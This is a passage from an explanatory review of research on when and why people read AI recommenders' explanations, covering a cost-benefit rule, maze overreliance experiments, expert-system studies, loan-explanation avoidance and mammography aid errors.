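| Expected gain from reading | $74.07 | $2.89 |
| Expected cost of reading | $3.41 | $3.98 |

A user who follows the rule reads the explanation after a conflict and skips it after a match. Researchers keep finding this habit, and users who have it need not be lazy or too trusting, since someone who knew every number in the example would do the same.

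Reading the explanation after a conflict gains about $71 more than it costs, while reading it after a match loses only about $1.09. A small change in the figures could therefore reverse the decision not to read after a match, but not the decision to read after a conflict.

An experienced user can reasonably skip most explanations mainly because their own expectation has already served as a rough check, and less because the recommender is reliable. For a user with no expectations, perhaps because they were new to the job, every proposal would have the same 5% chance of being wrong. Reading an explanation would gain $12.50 and cost $3.90, so that user should read every one, even though the recommender is right 95% of the time.

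The example shows only that, after a conflict, reading the explanation is better than accepting the proposal unread. The user could also reject the proposal outright. With these figures, rejecting a surprising proposal would cost about $70 on average, because 70.4% of such proposals are right and each right one is worth $100. Reading the explanation and accepting the proposal unless an error is revealed would cost about $77, because half of the wrong proposals would still be accepted. When explanations are weak, users can therefore do better by rejecting surprising proposals without reading the explanations.

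### Do people respond to costs and benefits?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested a similar idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argued that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit, and often find it more worthwhile to rely on the AI. Some earlier researchers had instead attributed overreliance to cognitive biases that explanations could not overcome. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, changing the effort or the benefit should change how often people overrely.

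In five studies, 731 online workers had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. The mazes were easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50). Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the path that the AI had supposedly taken. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, this path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake. Participants were told whether their answers were right during practice, but not in the main part of the study.

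The first study, with 340 people, varied the difficulty of the maze. Half saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze and half had no explanation. The second kept the 170 who had seen highlights and added 170 who read the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze. The fourth study gave 114 people hard mazes and paid them one cent for each correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

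The table gives the differences in overreliance in the units of the study's statistical model, not percentages. A positive number means more overreliance in the condition named first, and an interval that includes zero means the study found no clear difference.

| Comparison | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Medium against easy mazes, no explanation | 3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 |
| No explanation against highlights, easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
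| No explanation against highlights, medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| No explanation against highlights, hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written directions against highlights, medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written directions against highlights, hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| One cent against 50 cents, hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

People overrelied more when the maze was harder to solve on their own. Highlights made no difference in easy mazes, where people could find the exit about as quickly without them, but they reduced overreliance in hard ones. The researchers had also expected highlights to help in medium mazes, but the result there was unclear. Written directions were no better than no explanation at any difficulty. They contained the same information as the highlights, but readers had to trace each step on the maze, so checking took much more effort.

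The third study made mistakes easier to see. It combined 255 participants from the first two studies with 31 new ones, all of whom had hard mazes. For 16 of the new participants, the highlighted path stopped where it hit a wall, and for the other 15 it turned blue from that point on. Nobody who saw the blue path accepted a wrong suggestion. This result covers only about 45 decisions (15 people with three wrong suggestions each), and the study was exploratory, but it suggests that people do not follow a recommendation when they can see at a glance that it is wrong.

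In the fifth study, 76 people chose whether to do a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits or with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice to estimate how much each person would give up for the explanation. People gave up about 17 credits more for highlights in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 credits more for highlights than for written directions. A hundred credits were worth ten cents at most, so these differences were only a cent or two.

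The payments in the fourth study illustrate the rule. These studies paid $4 for about 20 minutes, or a third of a cent per second. If one suggestion in five is wrong and reading the explanation always exposes the error, reading is worth 0.2 cents when a correct answer earns one cent and 10 cents when it earns 50. If participants valued their time at the basic rate of pay, they should have spent up to about half a second on an explanation in the first case and 30 seconds in the second. Nobody can trace a path through a hard maze in half a second, so at one cent it was reasonable not to try. Most online experiments on overreliance pay people little for being right, and some of the carelessness they report may be a sensible response to that.

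These results support the rule's direction more than its details. Participants relied less on wrong suggestions when errors were easier to see and when right answers paid more, but nobody tested whether they read as much as they should have. The researchers recorded answers but not clicks or gaze, so they couldn't tell whether a participant who avoided a mistake had read the explanation or solved the maze alone, and a larger bonus rewards both. The AI's error rate was also about the same throughout, and participants were never told what it was. The studies therefore cannot show whether people read less as p falls, which is the part of the rule that matters most for a recommender that is usually right.

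The explanations were also unusually good. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately made them "perfect", so that every mistake was visible as a path crossing a wall. A list of factor weights doesn't expose mistakes this way, and a reader can understand all of it without learning whether the recommendation is right. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos acknowledged that developers have few techniques that make checking an answer much easier than doing the task by hand.

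People outside the laboratory describe their checking in similar terms. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of chatbot users, 38% of participants said they always verify what they are told and 51% said they do so selectively. Their reasons included the stakes and how well they knew the subject. One participant checked when an answer "really has to be correct", as for a university essay. These are self-reports, and the 38% is probably too high, but the selective group at least claims to consider L.

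Vasconcelos and colleagues also mention a study of clinicians who had no time to read explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had passed clinical validation. This request is reasonable under the rule, because good validation gives an estimate of p that the clinician can use for every patient, while reading an explanation incurs c each time.

If the only evidence that reading an explanation felt like too much effort is that the user skipped it, an account like this can excuse any failure to check. Dekker and Hollnagel made the same criticism of complacency. It has less force against the maze studies, where the researchers set the required effort and the payments themselves and registered most of their predictions in advance. One of those predictions, about medium mazes, failed.

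### Misjudging the chance of an error

The rule justifies skipping an explanation only if the user's estimate of p is roughly right, and users of a reliable system have little to base an estimate on. In the worked example, about one expected proposal in 87 is wrong. A user who accepted 100 of them and later learned every outcome would still have a 31% chance of seeing no errors. The user would need about 260 correct results in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate was no higher than 1.2%.

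Many users never learn how the recommendations turned out. A rejected loan applicant, for example, never has the chance to repay, so the lender can't learn whether the rejection was a mistake. Without outcomes, a user who has seen no errors knows almost nothing about the error rate p, because they would also have seen none if it were much higher. Respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) seemed aware of this gap. Several wanted more information about accuracy, and one asked "how frequently AI is wrong".

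The rule depends on p for the case at hand, so knowing the average would not be enough. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared how people checked right and wrong answers from a language model. When the system did not display its uncertainty, people's checking did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so they apparently had little sense of which answers were doubtful. When it showed how uncertain it was about the answer as a whole, participants reported an internet search for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. Showing uncertainty about particular relations within the answer had a similar effect on link clicks, which participants made for 20% of wrong answers and 12% of right ones. Showing it for individual tokens, the fragments of text that make up the answer, made no significant difference. People can therefore direct their checking better when they have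 a usable signal, but even with the best of these signals, they reported no search for about half of the wrong answers.

Checking an explanation also teaches the user something about how often the recommender is wrong, which helps in later decisions. The rule doesn't include this benefit, so someone who decides each case separately will check too little, especially early on, when they know least. After a long run of unread explanations, they may be confident in an estimate of p that they have never tested. An occasional check can therefore be worthwhile even when the benefit in the case at hand doesn't justify the effort.

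### When reliability changes

An accurate estimate can also go out of date. A developer may update the recommender, or a hospital may start to admit patients unlike those in the training data. Suppose the error rate in the worked example doubles from 5% to 10% and nothing else changes. After a match, p rises from 1.2% to 2.4%, and reading an explanation is now worth $6.02 and costs $3.95, so the user should begin to read every explanation.

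The user would get little warning of this change. The share of proposals that surprise them would rise from 13.5% to 17%, which a busy person could easily miss or put down to an odd week. The expected proposals would look the same as before, and the user would no longer be reading the explanations that might reveal the change. Skipping the explanations for expected proposals can therefore be right when the user starts doing it and wrong a month later, even if the user does nothing differently.

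A match with the user's expectation is less reassuring in unusual cases, even if the recommender has not changed. The expectation is a useful check only if it tends to be right when the recommender is wrong. If a rare disease looks like a common one, the user and the recommender may both settle on the common one. If only 50% of wrong proposals conflicted with the user's expectation, instead of 80%, p after a match would be 2.8%, and reading the explanation would again be worthwhile at the original error rate of 5%. But users can't easily recognize such cases, because they look ordinary to them.

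### When someone else bears the loss

The rule doesn't specify whose losses L and M are. If a doctor accepts a wrong dose, the patient may die, while the doctor may face an awkward conversation. In the worked example, suppose the user bears only $10 of the $500 loss and a customer bears the rest. After a conflict, the user's expected gain from reading the explanation is $1.48, less than the $2 it costs them to read it. A user who considered only their own interests would skip every explanation, even for the most suspicious proposals. This would be bad for the customer even if the user judged p perfectly and had calibrated trust in the recommender.

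Professional duty and legal liability exist partly to close this gap, and many people care about their patients and customers anyway. But an employer can widen it again by measuring staff on speed. Only the employee is then worse off for reading explanations, because they miss targets, while most of the benefit goes to people outside the organisation. Moray and Inagaki's point about design applies too, since a manager who sets a target of 40 cases an hour has largely decided how many explanations the staff will read.

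Losses can also spread well beyond a single case. *AI-Augmented Research* considers a question with two possible answers and a body of papers about it. A share s of the papers simply report the AI's answer, and the rest come from careful authors who are right with probability q. When the AI is wrong, a summary that follows the majority is still right if

(1 − s) × q > ½.

If careful authors are right 90% of the time, for instance, the summary will still be right when the AI is wrong, as long as fewer than about 44% of the papers copy the AI's answer. Above that share, the summary is wrong whenever the AI is, and everyone who uses it gets the same error. Each author who copied the answer may have judged correctly that checking one more paper was not worth the time, but none had reason to count the loss to readers who could no longer find an independent answer.

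## What makes people open an explanation?

People who followed the rule for reading explanations would open them mainly when an answer conflicted with what they expected. In the early 1990s, researchers began recording how people use explanations, and they have repeatedly found that this kind of conflict is one of the main triggers. But some people read explanations for answers they already accept, and others reject a surprising answer without asking for an explanation.

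### Expert systems and perceived anomalies

Explanations first became common in expert systems, programs that apply rules and facts collected from specialists. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for bacterial infections and could display the rules behind its advice. Other designers copied this feature, and people in the field came to assume that every expert system needed it. In the 1993 thesis *An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems*, Dhaliwal objected that nobody had shown that users read the explanations or benefited from them.

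In *Explanations from intelligent systems* (1999), Gregor and Benbasat reviewed the existing studies and concluded that explanations matter to users in three circumstances: when something looks anomalous, when they want to learn, and when they need a specific piece of knowledge to take part in solving the problem. They also found that people won't use an explanation that takes "too much" effort to get. Effort can therefore keep users from opening an explanation in any of these circumstances, as the cost c does in the rule for reading explanations.

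Much of the evidence about anomalies comes from asking people to think aloud. In recordings of people using a financial analysis system, users asked for explanations because they had trouble understanding the system, and that trouble came from various anomalies they perceived in its output. Anomalies include more than expectation conflicts. A user might think the conclusion is wrong, but might also notice two figures that don't seem to fit together or come across a term they don't know.

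*An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations* (Mao, 1995) tested how much the effort of reaching an explanation matters. In the study, 26 experienced professionals and 29 accounting students worked on a realistic financial analysis problem, using one of two systems that contained the same information. One system presented its explanations as ordinary text, and the other let users follow links to deeper explanations. Both novices and experts requested significantly more of the deep explanations when they had links, and the links also improved the accuracy of their decisions. Since the content was the same, at least some of the people with ordinary text would probably have read more of the explanations if they had been easier to reach.

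Professionals and students also asked for different types of explanation. Expert systems of this period typically offered three. A How explanation traces the steps that led to a conclusion, a Why explanation justifies the conclusion from the principles of the subject, and a Strategic explanation describes the system's general approach to the problem. How explanations made up a much larger share of the professionals' requests than of the students', and Why and Strategic explanations made up a smaller share. An experienced analyst presumably knows why a low cash ratio is a bad sign and wants to see how the system got from the accounts to its verdict, while a student may need to learn the principle first.

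When an explanation is offered also affects who opens it. Some systems offer general explanations while the user is entering information (feedforward) and explain the result afterwards (feedback). In an experiment with 146 insolvency professionals, novices used more of the feedforward explanations than experts did, while experts were more likely to use the feedback explanations. This fits the idea that novices read explanations mainly to learn and experts mainly to check.

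Dhaliwal ran his own experiment with 80 novices and experts, again on financial analysis. People used feedback explanations significantly more than feedforward ones, so they mostly asked for explanations once they had a result to question. Expertise affected which types of explanation they chose but not what proportion they used. People who used more feedback explanations made more accurate judgements but did not rate the explanations as more useful. Heavier use of feedforward explanations did not improve accuracy but was associated with higher usefulness ratings. People may therefore be poor judges of which explanations help them.

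Dhaliwal also found that people used the most explanations when they agreed moderately with the system, and the fewest when they agreed very strongly or hardly at all. If conflict alone drove requests, the people who disagreed most should have requested the most explanations.

One possible reason is that someone who is certain the system is wrong has nothing to gain from its reasons. In the worked example, rejecting a surprising proposal outright led to a slightly smaller average loss than reading a weak explanation, and the doctors in the intensive care simulation stopped most of the dangerous doses without looking longer at the explanations. On this view, explanations appeal most to people in doubt, so a conflict with the system leads people to read only if it leaves them unsure who is right. Alternatively, the people with very low agreement may have given up on the system altogether. Reading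 may also have affected agreement, by partly persuading sceptics. Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996), in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations*, kept agreement as one of the main influences on explanation seeking, along with expertise and the type of explanation.

People also open explanations when they need help to finish a task, even if nothing has surprised them. Gregor, in *Explanation from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving*, studied 41 users of a working system for personal financial planning. They used explanations more on problems they had to solve together with the system than on other problems. The difference was larger among users who had explored the explanations more fully in a guided session beforehand. Gregor connected the greater use of explanations with the "production paradox" seen in the use of online help, where people are too busy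 working to learn things that would make the work easier. This obstacle disappears when the work itself requires the explanation. Users who consulted more explanations also solved the problems better, although keener or more capable users may have been more likely to do both.

### Why a conflict raises a question

Psychologists and philosophers have long observed that people who ask "why?" usually have an alternative in mind. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan et al., 2021), a framework for designing explanations for people without technical training, cites a review by Miller that describes explanations as contrastive. The full question is "why this rather than that?", even when the speaker leaves out the second half.

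Suppose a doctor expects to give a patient 100 ml of fluid an hour and the recommender suggests 300. The doctor will want to know why it suggested 300 rather than 100. A doctor who had expected 300 would already have their own reasons for it and no alternative to compare it with. The system might have reached 300 in a different way, but nothing would prompt the doctor to wonder about that.

A conflict also gives the reader something to look for. The doctor who expected 100 ml may have been worried about the patient's weak heart, and can scan the explanation to see whether the system took it into account. This is faster than reading the whole explanation and more likely to expose a mistake, so a conflict, which raises p, can also raise d and lower c.

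However, many explanations do not answer the contrastive question. A list of factor weights shows what pushed the system towards 300 ml, but not why the system preferred 300 ml to 100 ml. The doctor has to work out the comparison, and may decide after a few attempts that the explanation is not worth opening. In the intensive care simulation, the text comparing the recommended dose with its alternatives came closer to an answer, but it compared estimates of future reward rather than clinical reasons.

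The explanation itself can also be surprising. In *The Impact of an Explanation-Induced Expectation Violation*, de Zoeten suggests that explanations may affect people's views of a system only after its result has violated their expectations. His study found that when the explanation violated their expectations, people trusted the system less and saw it as less fair and less capable. This loss of trust may be deserved, because a recommender that gives the expected answer for an absurd reason will probably fail on some later case. Users who open explanations only after surprising answers will miss this kind of warning.

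### How often people want an explanation in ordinary use

Participants in laboratory studies are shown an explanation and have little else to do. In *Are Explanations Always Important?*, Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012) instead studied systems that people already used in daily life. These systems adapted to each user, and the researchers described them as low-cost. They first interviewed 21 people, who tended to feel that looking at an explanation wasn't worth it. Then 14 people kept a diary for two weeks and wanted an explanation in only 7% of their entries.

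Participants recorded in the diary whether they wanted explanations, not whether they opened them, so the rate of use could have been even lower. The interviews also suggested that people did not always need explanations to understand these systems reasonably well. The study covered only 14 people using systems whose mistakes did little harm, so it is weak evidence of how often a pharmacist or loan officer would want explanations. When a bad suggestion does almost no harm, L in the rule is tiny, and the rule would predict a figure like 7%.

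Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2025), in *To Explain Or Not To Explain*, interviewed 30 people who spent at least two hours a day on Facebook. They mostly wanted explanations when the platform suggested unfamiliar content, which sometimes startled them. They also wanted to know how the platform was using their personal data, which is a different motive from checking whether a recommendation is good. A suggestion that fits someone's interests perfectly could make them more curious about their data. Most participants had not yet seen such explanations, so they were describing what they thought they would want.

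The importance of a choice may affect which recommendations people want explained. In *User Needs for Explanations of Recommendations*, Tran, Felfernig and colleagues tested three systems with 553 people, recommending restaurants, short trips and long-term accommodation. For accommodation, the most important choice of the three, users tended to look at the explanation when they were dissatisfied with the recommended item. For restaurants and trips, they tended to look when they were satisfied. Perhaps a person who dislikes a restaurant moves on to the next suggestion, while a person looking for a home for several years wants to know whether the system has misunderstood their requirements.

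This explanation is tentative because Tran and colleagues found no statistically reliable relation between the type of item and people's need for explanations. An earlier experiment by Tran and others also found that people looked at explanations of film recommendations when they were less satisfied, and choosing a film is hardly more important than choosing a holiday. Dissatisfaction is also not quite the same as an expectation conflict, because someone who expects a poor recommendation and receives one can be dissatisfied without being surprised.

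### When the AI disagrees with the user's own answer

Spillner and colleagues measured how disagreeing with an AI's suggestion affected the time people spent on it. They analyzed data from 283 people, who each made 15 predictions about university students using a table of grades, credits, family background and finances. Participants gave a first answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. Seventy-two of them got no explanation with it, and the rest saw factor weights shown as shading, a bar chart or text. The AI was right in 73% of cases and participants' first answers were right in 65.5%, so there were many disagreements, and either side could be wrong.

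Participants spent 54% as long on their final answer when the AI agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed. This is the clearest sign that people engage less with a suggestion that confirms what they think. But some of that time had nothing to do with explanations, because the ratio was about the same in all four groups, including the one with no explanation to read. People who disagree with a suggestion also need time to decide whether to change their answer. When the AI agreed, participants had no such decision to make, and they changed their answer in only 0.68% of cases.

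The study's statistical model gives a rough idea of how much of the extra time went on the explanation. In the model, a disagreement with no explanation takes about 4.0 seconds, and an agreement takes 54% of that, or 2.2 seconds. Text explanations multiply both times by about four, to 16.1 and 8.8 seconds. Disagreement therefore added 1.8 seconds without an explanation and 7.3 seconds with text. The difference of 5.5 seconds is a reasonable estimate of how much longer people spent on the text because the AI disagreed with them, though they may have spent some of that time thinking about what they had read.

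Participants also spent longer on the suggestion if they had taken longer over their own answer, perhaps because they were less sure of it. Neither familiarity with AI nor self-rated knowledge of the subject made a significant difference. About three quarters of the variation in time that the statistical model left unexplained was between decisions by the same person, and about a quarter was between people. Someone's general trust in AI would appear mainly as a difference between people, so it probably accounts for less of the variation than the particulars of each case.

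Most participants (87%) missed the hidden instruction, which fits the same account because the AI had agreed with everyone on that case. But this doesn't show that they missed it because the AI agreed with them. No hidden instruction appeared in the explanation of a suggestion that participants disagreed with, and perhaps most people would have missed it there too.

Another weakness is that the researchers only observed whether the AI agreed with a participant and did not assign it. People who disagree with a fairly accurate AI are more likely to have found the case difficult, and difficult cases take longer anyway. The statistical model adjusted for differences between cases and for the time each person spent on the first answer, which only partly solves this problem. A stricter experiment would choose the AI's suggestion at random after the participant answered, so that the same person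 could see the AI agree or disagree on the same case.

The two-step workflow may also have made conflicts more noticeable than usual. Participants had already committed to an answer, so they could hardly overlook a suggestion that contradicted it. Spillner and colleagues believe the pattern also holds for systems that show their suggestion immediately, since people often form a quick opinion anyway. But when forming an opinion takes longer, a user might see the suggestion first and never form an expectation that it could contradict.

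Longer consideration did not make participants very good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. They switched in 42.9% of disagreements overall, which implies that the AI was right in about 64% of them. Someone who always switched would therefore have done better than the participants, who ended up with the right answer in about 55% of disagreements. Both figures are approximate because the published rates are rounded. Across all the cases, participants' accuracy rose to 72.3% after they saw the suggestions, about the same as the AI's accuracy on its own.

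Some explanations changed people's minds without helping them discriminate. The table shows how often different groups switched to the AI's answer after a disagreement.

| Group | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience with AI, all conditions | 47.1% | 32.3% | 14.8 |
| No experience with AI, all conditions | 51.0% | 40.2% | 10.8 |
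| Experience with AI, text | 51.1% | 36.9% | 14.2 |
| No experience with AI, text | 76.7% | 73.3% | 3.4 |
| Experience with AI, bar chart | 53.0% | 59.0% | −6.0 |

People without AI experience who read the text explanation switched to the AI's suggestion about three times in four, almost regardless of whether it was right. Both the text and the bar chart made people more likely to switch than having no explanation. The shading had no clear effect, even though it contained the same kind of information. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because some subgroups must have been small and the researchers compared them without a formal test. But if an explanation is equally persuasive for right and wrong suggestions, opening it more often won't reduce errors.

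The participants were paid and recruited through the research website Prolific, and none had a job that made them an expert in student support. Their average age was 28, and 108 of them were students. They got no feedback after each case on whether they had been right, so they couldn't learn how far to trust the AI. The analysis was also exploratory. The researchers had meant to compare workflows and styles of explanation, and chose these questions after noticing how little time people spent on the explanations. The results are good evidence that agreement and short reading times go together, but another experiment would need to confirm the size of the effect.

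### Surprises better than the user expected

A result can also conflict with expectations by being better than promised. Yuan Sun and colleagues tested this with an invented dating site in *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?* (2026). Penn State's *To explain or not?* describes the procedure. The site asked 227 single people in the United States about their interests and the traits they wanted in a partner, and told them it normally found five "Top Picks" for each user. Some participants then saw five, while others saw two or ten, with a message that this was not the usual number. The site also gave each participant a detailed explanation of its algorithm, a short one or none.

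Sun told Penn State that people who got ten picks were curious about why, although she had expected them to be content. To explain this, her colleague S. Shyam Sundar suggested that a person who gets more matches than expected might worry that their criteria were too broad, while someone who gets only two might wonder what is wrong with them. In both cases, the surprised user has a question about themselves as well as the algorithm that a good result doesn't answer.

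The published results mostly concern trust. Detailed explanations increased people's trust and their sense of understanding the system when it found more or fewer matches than promised, while short explanations worked better when it found the promised number. Penn State's account differs slightly, crediting a simple explanation with raising trust when the site found more matches. The published paper is the better authority, but both sources indicate that people have less use for a long explanation when the result is what they expected.

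Participants in the dating experiment expected five matches only because the site had just announced that number. They had no opinion of their own about how many they should get, whereas a pharmacist who thinks a dose is too high has independent grounds for doubt. The experiment is therefore better evidence that surprise makes people curious than that it makes them check for mistakes.

Even when a recommendation surprises people, looking for an explanation may not change what they do. In *Explanation seeking and anomalous recommendation adherence*, Jenkin, Kelley and colleagues ran an experiment set in the online rental market. Participants were less likely to follow an anomalous recommendation when it looked like a loss than when it looked like a gain, although this effect was weaker when the adviser was an AI rather than a person. Seeking an explanation had only a limited effect on whether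 they followed the advice. A person who dislikes a recommendation may open the explanation out of curiosity, or to be fair to the system, and still reject the recommendation.

### Learning, confidence and having to give reasons

Jin and colleagues explored other motives by interviewing 32 people without technical training. They gave participants cards illustrating 12 forms of explanation for AI systems in health, safety, finance and education. Participants sorted the cards and discussed which ones they would use and for what. Their purposes included resolving a disagreement with the AI, judging how far to trust it, detecting bias, learning from it and improving the outcome it predicted.

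Some of these purposes depend more on surprise than others. Jin and colleagues give the example of a tool that estimates house prices. An estate agent may open the explanation because the estimate is far from their own, while a seller may open it to find out what would make the house worth more. The seller can use the explanation even if the estimate is what they expected. Similarly, a student who got a diagnosis right may study the reasons for it to check their own reasoning.

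Someone who wants to be more confident before acting may read the explanation even when they expected the recommendation. This makes sense if their own opinion was little more than a guess, because agreement with a guess is weak evidence. But if the explanation would look just as convincing for a wrong recommendation, reading it would make them more confident without making them more likely to be right.

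People may also open an explanation because they need reasons to give someone else. A loan officer who turns down an application may have to tell the applicant why, and a doctor may have to record the grounds for an unusual prescription. The explanation is useful to them even when they don't doubt the recommendation. This need could lead people to inspect explanations much more often without verifying them more often, since someone who needs a reason for a letter can copy it without asking whether it is true. This motive is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than for surprise because the experiments described here did not test the effect of having to justify a decision.

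Given all these motives, opening an explanation may not be a sign of distrust. A student may open every explanation because they trust the system enough to learn from it, and a count of clicks cannot distinguish them from a sceptic looking for mistakes. In a fact-checking experiment, greater trust was associated with more use of explanations.

### Why people skip or avoid explanations

In *Explainable recommendations and calibrated trust*, Naiseh, Cemiloglu and colleagues (2020) had four doctors and 12 pharmacists from three British hospitals think aloud while deciding whether to approve prescriptions. Each worked through ten invented cases with a mock-up of an AI tool that explained every recommendation and was wrong in half the cases. Participants applied the explanations as intended in 46% of the 160 decisions and skipped or misapplied them in the rest.

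The researchers identified five reasons for skipping explanations. Some participants were not curious, and one said they had not expected the explanation to add anything new. Others wanted to finish the task and saw the explanation as an obstacle, particularly when they imagined using the tool on a busy ward. Some found the content redundant because it listed simple rules that any pharmacist knows. Long explanations also put people off. One participant ignored a description of how the whole model worked but read a short counterfactual explanation, which described how the patient's details would have to differ for the recommendation to change.

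The last reason was that the explanation didn't relate to the participant's work. According to one counterfactual, the tool would have approved the prescription if the patient had been 50. The participant called this irrational, because nobody can change a patient's age, and said they would have preferred something like a blood test result. Even if the counterfactual described the model accurately, it didn't help in deciding what to do for the patient.

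Trust is not among these five reasons. The participants mostly complained that the explanations took too long to read or told them nothing useful, which correspond to a high c and a low d in the rule. Trust may still have had an influence, since people who find a system convincing may not think to mention it, and their lack of curiosity could itself come from trust. The study was also small, and its tool was wrong half the time, which gave people less reason to trust it than most recommenders in use. But the study shows that even clinicians who have been told that a tool can explain its advice may skip the explanation because of the explanation itself.

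Other people avoid an explanation because they suspect they won't like what it contains. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* summarises experiments from a December 2025 working paper by the economist Alex Chan. In the main experiment, participants acted as loan officers and allocated a real, interest-free loan of $10,000 between two unemployed borrowers. An AI system had rated one borrower low risk and the other high risk. About 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation when offered it.

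Some participants earned a larger bonus if the loan was repaid, which aligned their interests with the lender's. They were more likely than the others to look at the risk scores and more likely to avoid the explanations, especially if they knew that the explanations might involve race or gender. In a version that drew attention to checking for fairness, they skipped the explanation about 10 percentage points more often than participants with neutral pay. This gap almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details. Many participants therefore apparently avoided the explanations not just to save effort, but because they wanted to use a profitable prediction without finding out whether it depended on something unfair.

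A loan officer with a bonus at stake might avoid an explanation because they strongly suspect that the system is biased. This is a different problem from a user who reads too little because the recommender is usually right. Making the explanation shorter and clearer would not help, and might even make it more unwelcome. Having to give reasons to others can lead people to open explanations, but here it discourages them, because someone who has read that a decision depended on race can no longer claim not to have known.

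Chan's second experiment removed the fairness issue and measured how much people would pay for an explanation. The AI had labelled a loan high risk, perhaps because the borrower had been out of work for two years, and the explanation would reveal whether that was the reason. After saying what they would pay, participants learned for free that the borrower had spent the two years studying full-time for a professional certificate, which was no cause for concern.

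This fact should have made the explanation more valuable, because participants needed it to tell whether the employment gap had caused the label. If it had, they would know that the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from the gap, but if something else had, they should still take the label seriously. Yet the amount they were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the experimenter guided them through the reasoning. Professionals often know things about a patient or a customer that the recommender does not, and they may tend to skip the explanation when it would tell them whether that knowledge matters.

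## Which wrong recommendations do users catch, and which do they miss?

Suppose a recommender proposes a dangerous dose to two doctors who open explanations mainly when a recommendation surprises them. The first thinks the dose looks odd and will probably read the explanation, but may still accept the dose. The second thinks it looks normal and will give it without reading the explanation. A better explanation might help the first doctor catch the error, but not the second. The number of errors that get through therefore depends on how often wrong recommendations surprise people and on what people learn from the explanations they read.

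### Counting the errors in the worked example

In the worked example, 5% of the recommender's proposals are wrong, and the user's expectations conflict with 80% of the wrong proposals and 10% of the right ones. The table covers 1,000 proposals to a user who reads the explanation after every conflict and at no other time.

| | After a conflict | After a match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right proposals | 95 | 855 | 950 |
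| Wrong proposals | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Explanations read | 135 | 0 | 135 |
| Wrong proposals caught | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong proposals accepted | 20 | 10 | 30 |

The user reads 135 explanations, catches 20 wrong recommendations and accepts 30 others that are also wrong. For 20 of those 30, the user reads the explanation but misses the problem. The other 10 match what the user expects, so the user never examines them.

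Reading the other 865 explanations would catch five more errors but leave the user about $940 worse off, so the user can reasonably let the 10 unexamined errors through.

Better explanations can help users catch an error only if they read the explanation. If reading always exposed a mistake, the user would catch all 40 surprising errors but still miss the 10 that matched the user's expectations.

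These figures assume that the user forms an expectation independently of the recommender. But someone who has used a system for years may come to expect whatever it usually proposes, and someone who sees the proposal before thinking about the case may never form their own view. If, as a result, only 40% of the wrong proposals conflict with the user's expectations and nothing else changes, the user catches 10 errors and accepts 40, 30 of them unexamined. Even perfect explanations would raise the number caught only to 20.

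The user probably wouldn't notice this. Surprises would fall from 135 to 115 in every 1,000 proposals, and only 17% of them would be errors, compared with 30% before. To the user, the recommender would seem to have improved, and most surprises would look like false alarms. The user would therefore see less reason to read explanations, even though reading every one would now be worthwhile.

### Errors that nobody examines

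Wrong recommendations that match users' expectations are hard to study because the user doesn't click, pause or object, and may never learn the outcome. Some of the best evidence comes from breast screening, where researchers can show new readers old mammograms whose outcomes are known.

*Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) studied a computer aid that marks areas of a mammogram where it detects possible signs of cancer. When the aid misses a cancer, it either marks the wrong area or leaves the mammogram unmarked. A reader who has also overlooked the cancer then sees nothing that conflicts with their opinion, and has no explanation to inspect because the aid gives no reasons for its marks.

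Twenty film readers used the aid on 60 cases, including 30 cancers. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the aid missed 20 of the cancers. The readers did unexpectedly badly, recalling only 52% of the women with cancer for further tests. To find out whether the cases were simply difficult, the researchers gave the same 60 to 19 other readers without the aid. When the aid had left a cancer unmarked, readers with the aid detected it 21% of the time, compared with 46% for readers without the aid.

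The researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers to groups at random. Some of the difference could therefore come from the readers themselves. But 12 of the 20 readers with the aid were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it. The rest were radiographers and breast clinicians. If radiologists are better than they are at finding cancers, this imbalance should have favoured the group with the aid.

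The readers with the aid also had reason to expect more from it, because they had all used it in an earlier clinical trial in which it missed about 30% of the cancers. In the new set it missed two thirds, and the researchers hid the change by keeping the number of correctly marked cancers close to what readers had seen before. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when an aid becomes less reliable without its users knowing. Readers may not miss this many cancers in ordinary screening, where cancers are much rarer and the aid's failures are less concentrated.

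Readers had instructions to examine the films normally before looking at the aid's output. If they had done this and kept to their first opinion, a missing mark could not have lowered their detection rate. Perhaps they searched less thoroughly because they knew the aid would follow, or perhaps they noticed something suspicious but let the missing mark override their opinion. Detection rates alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

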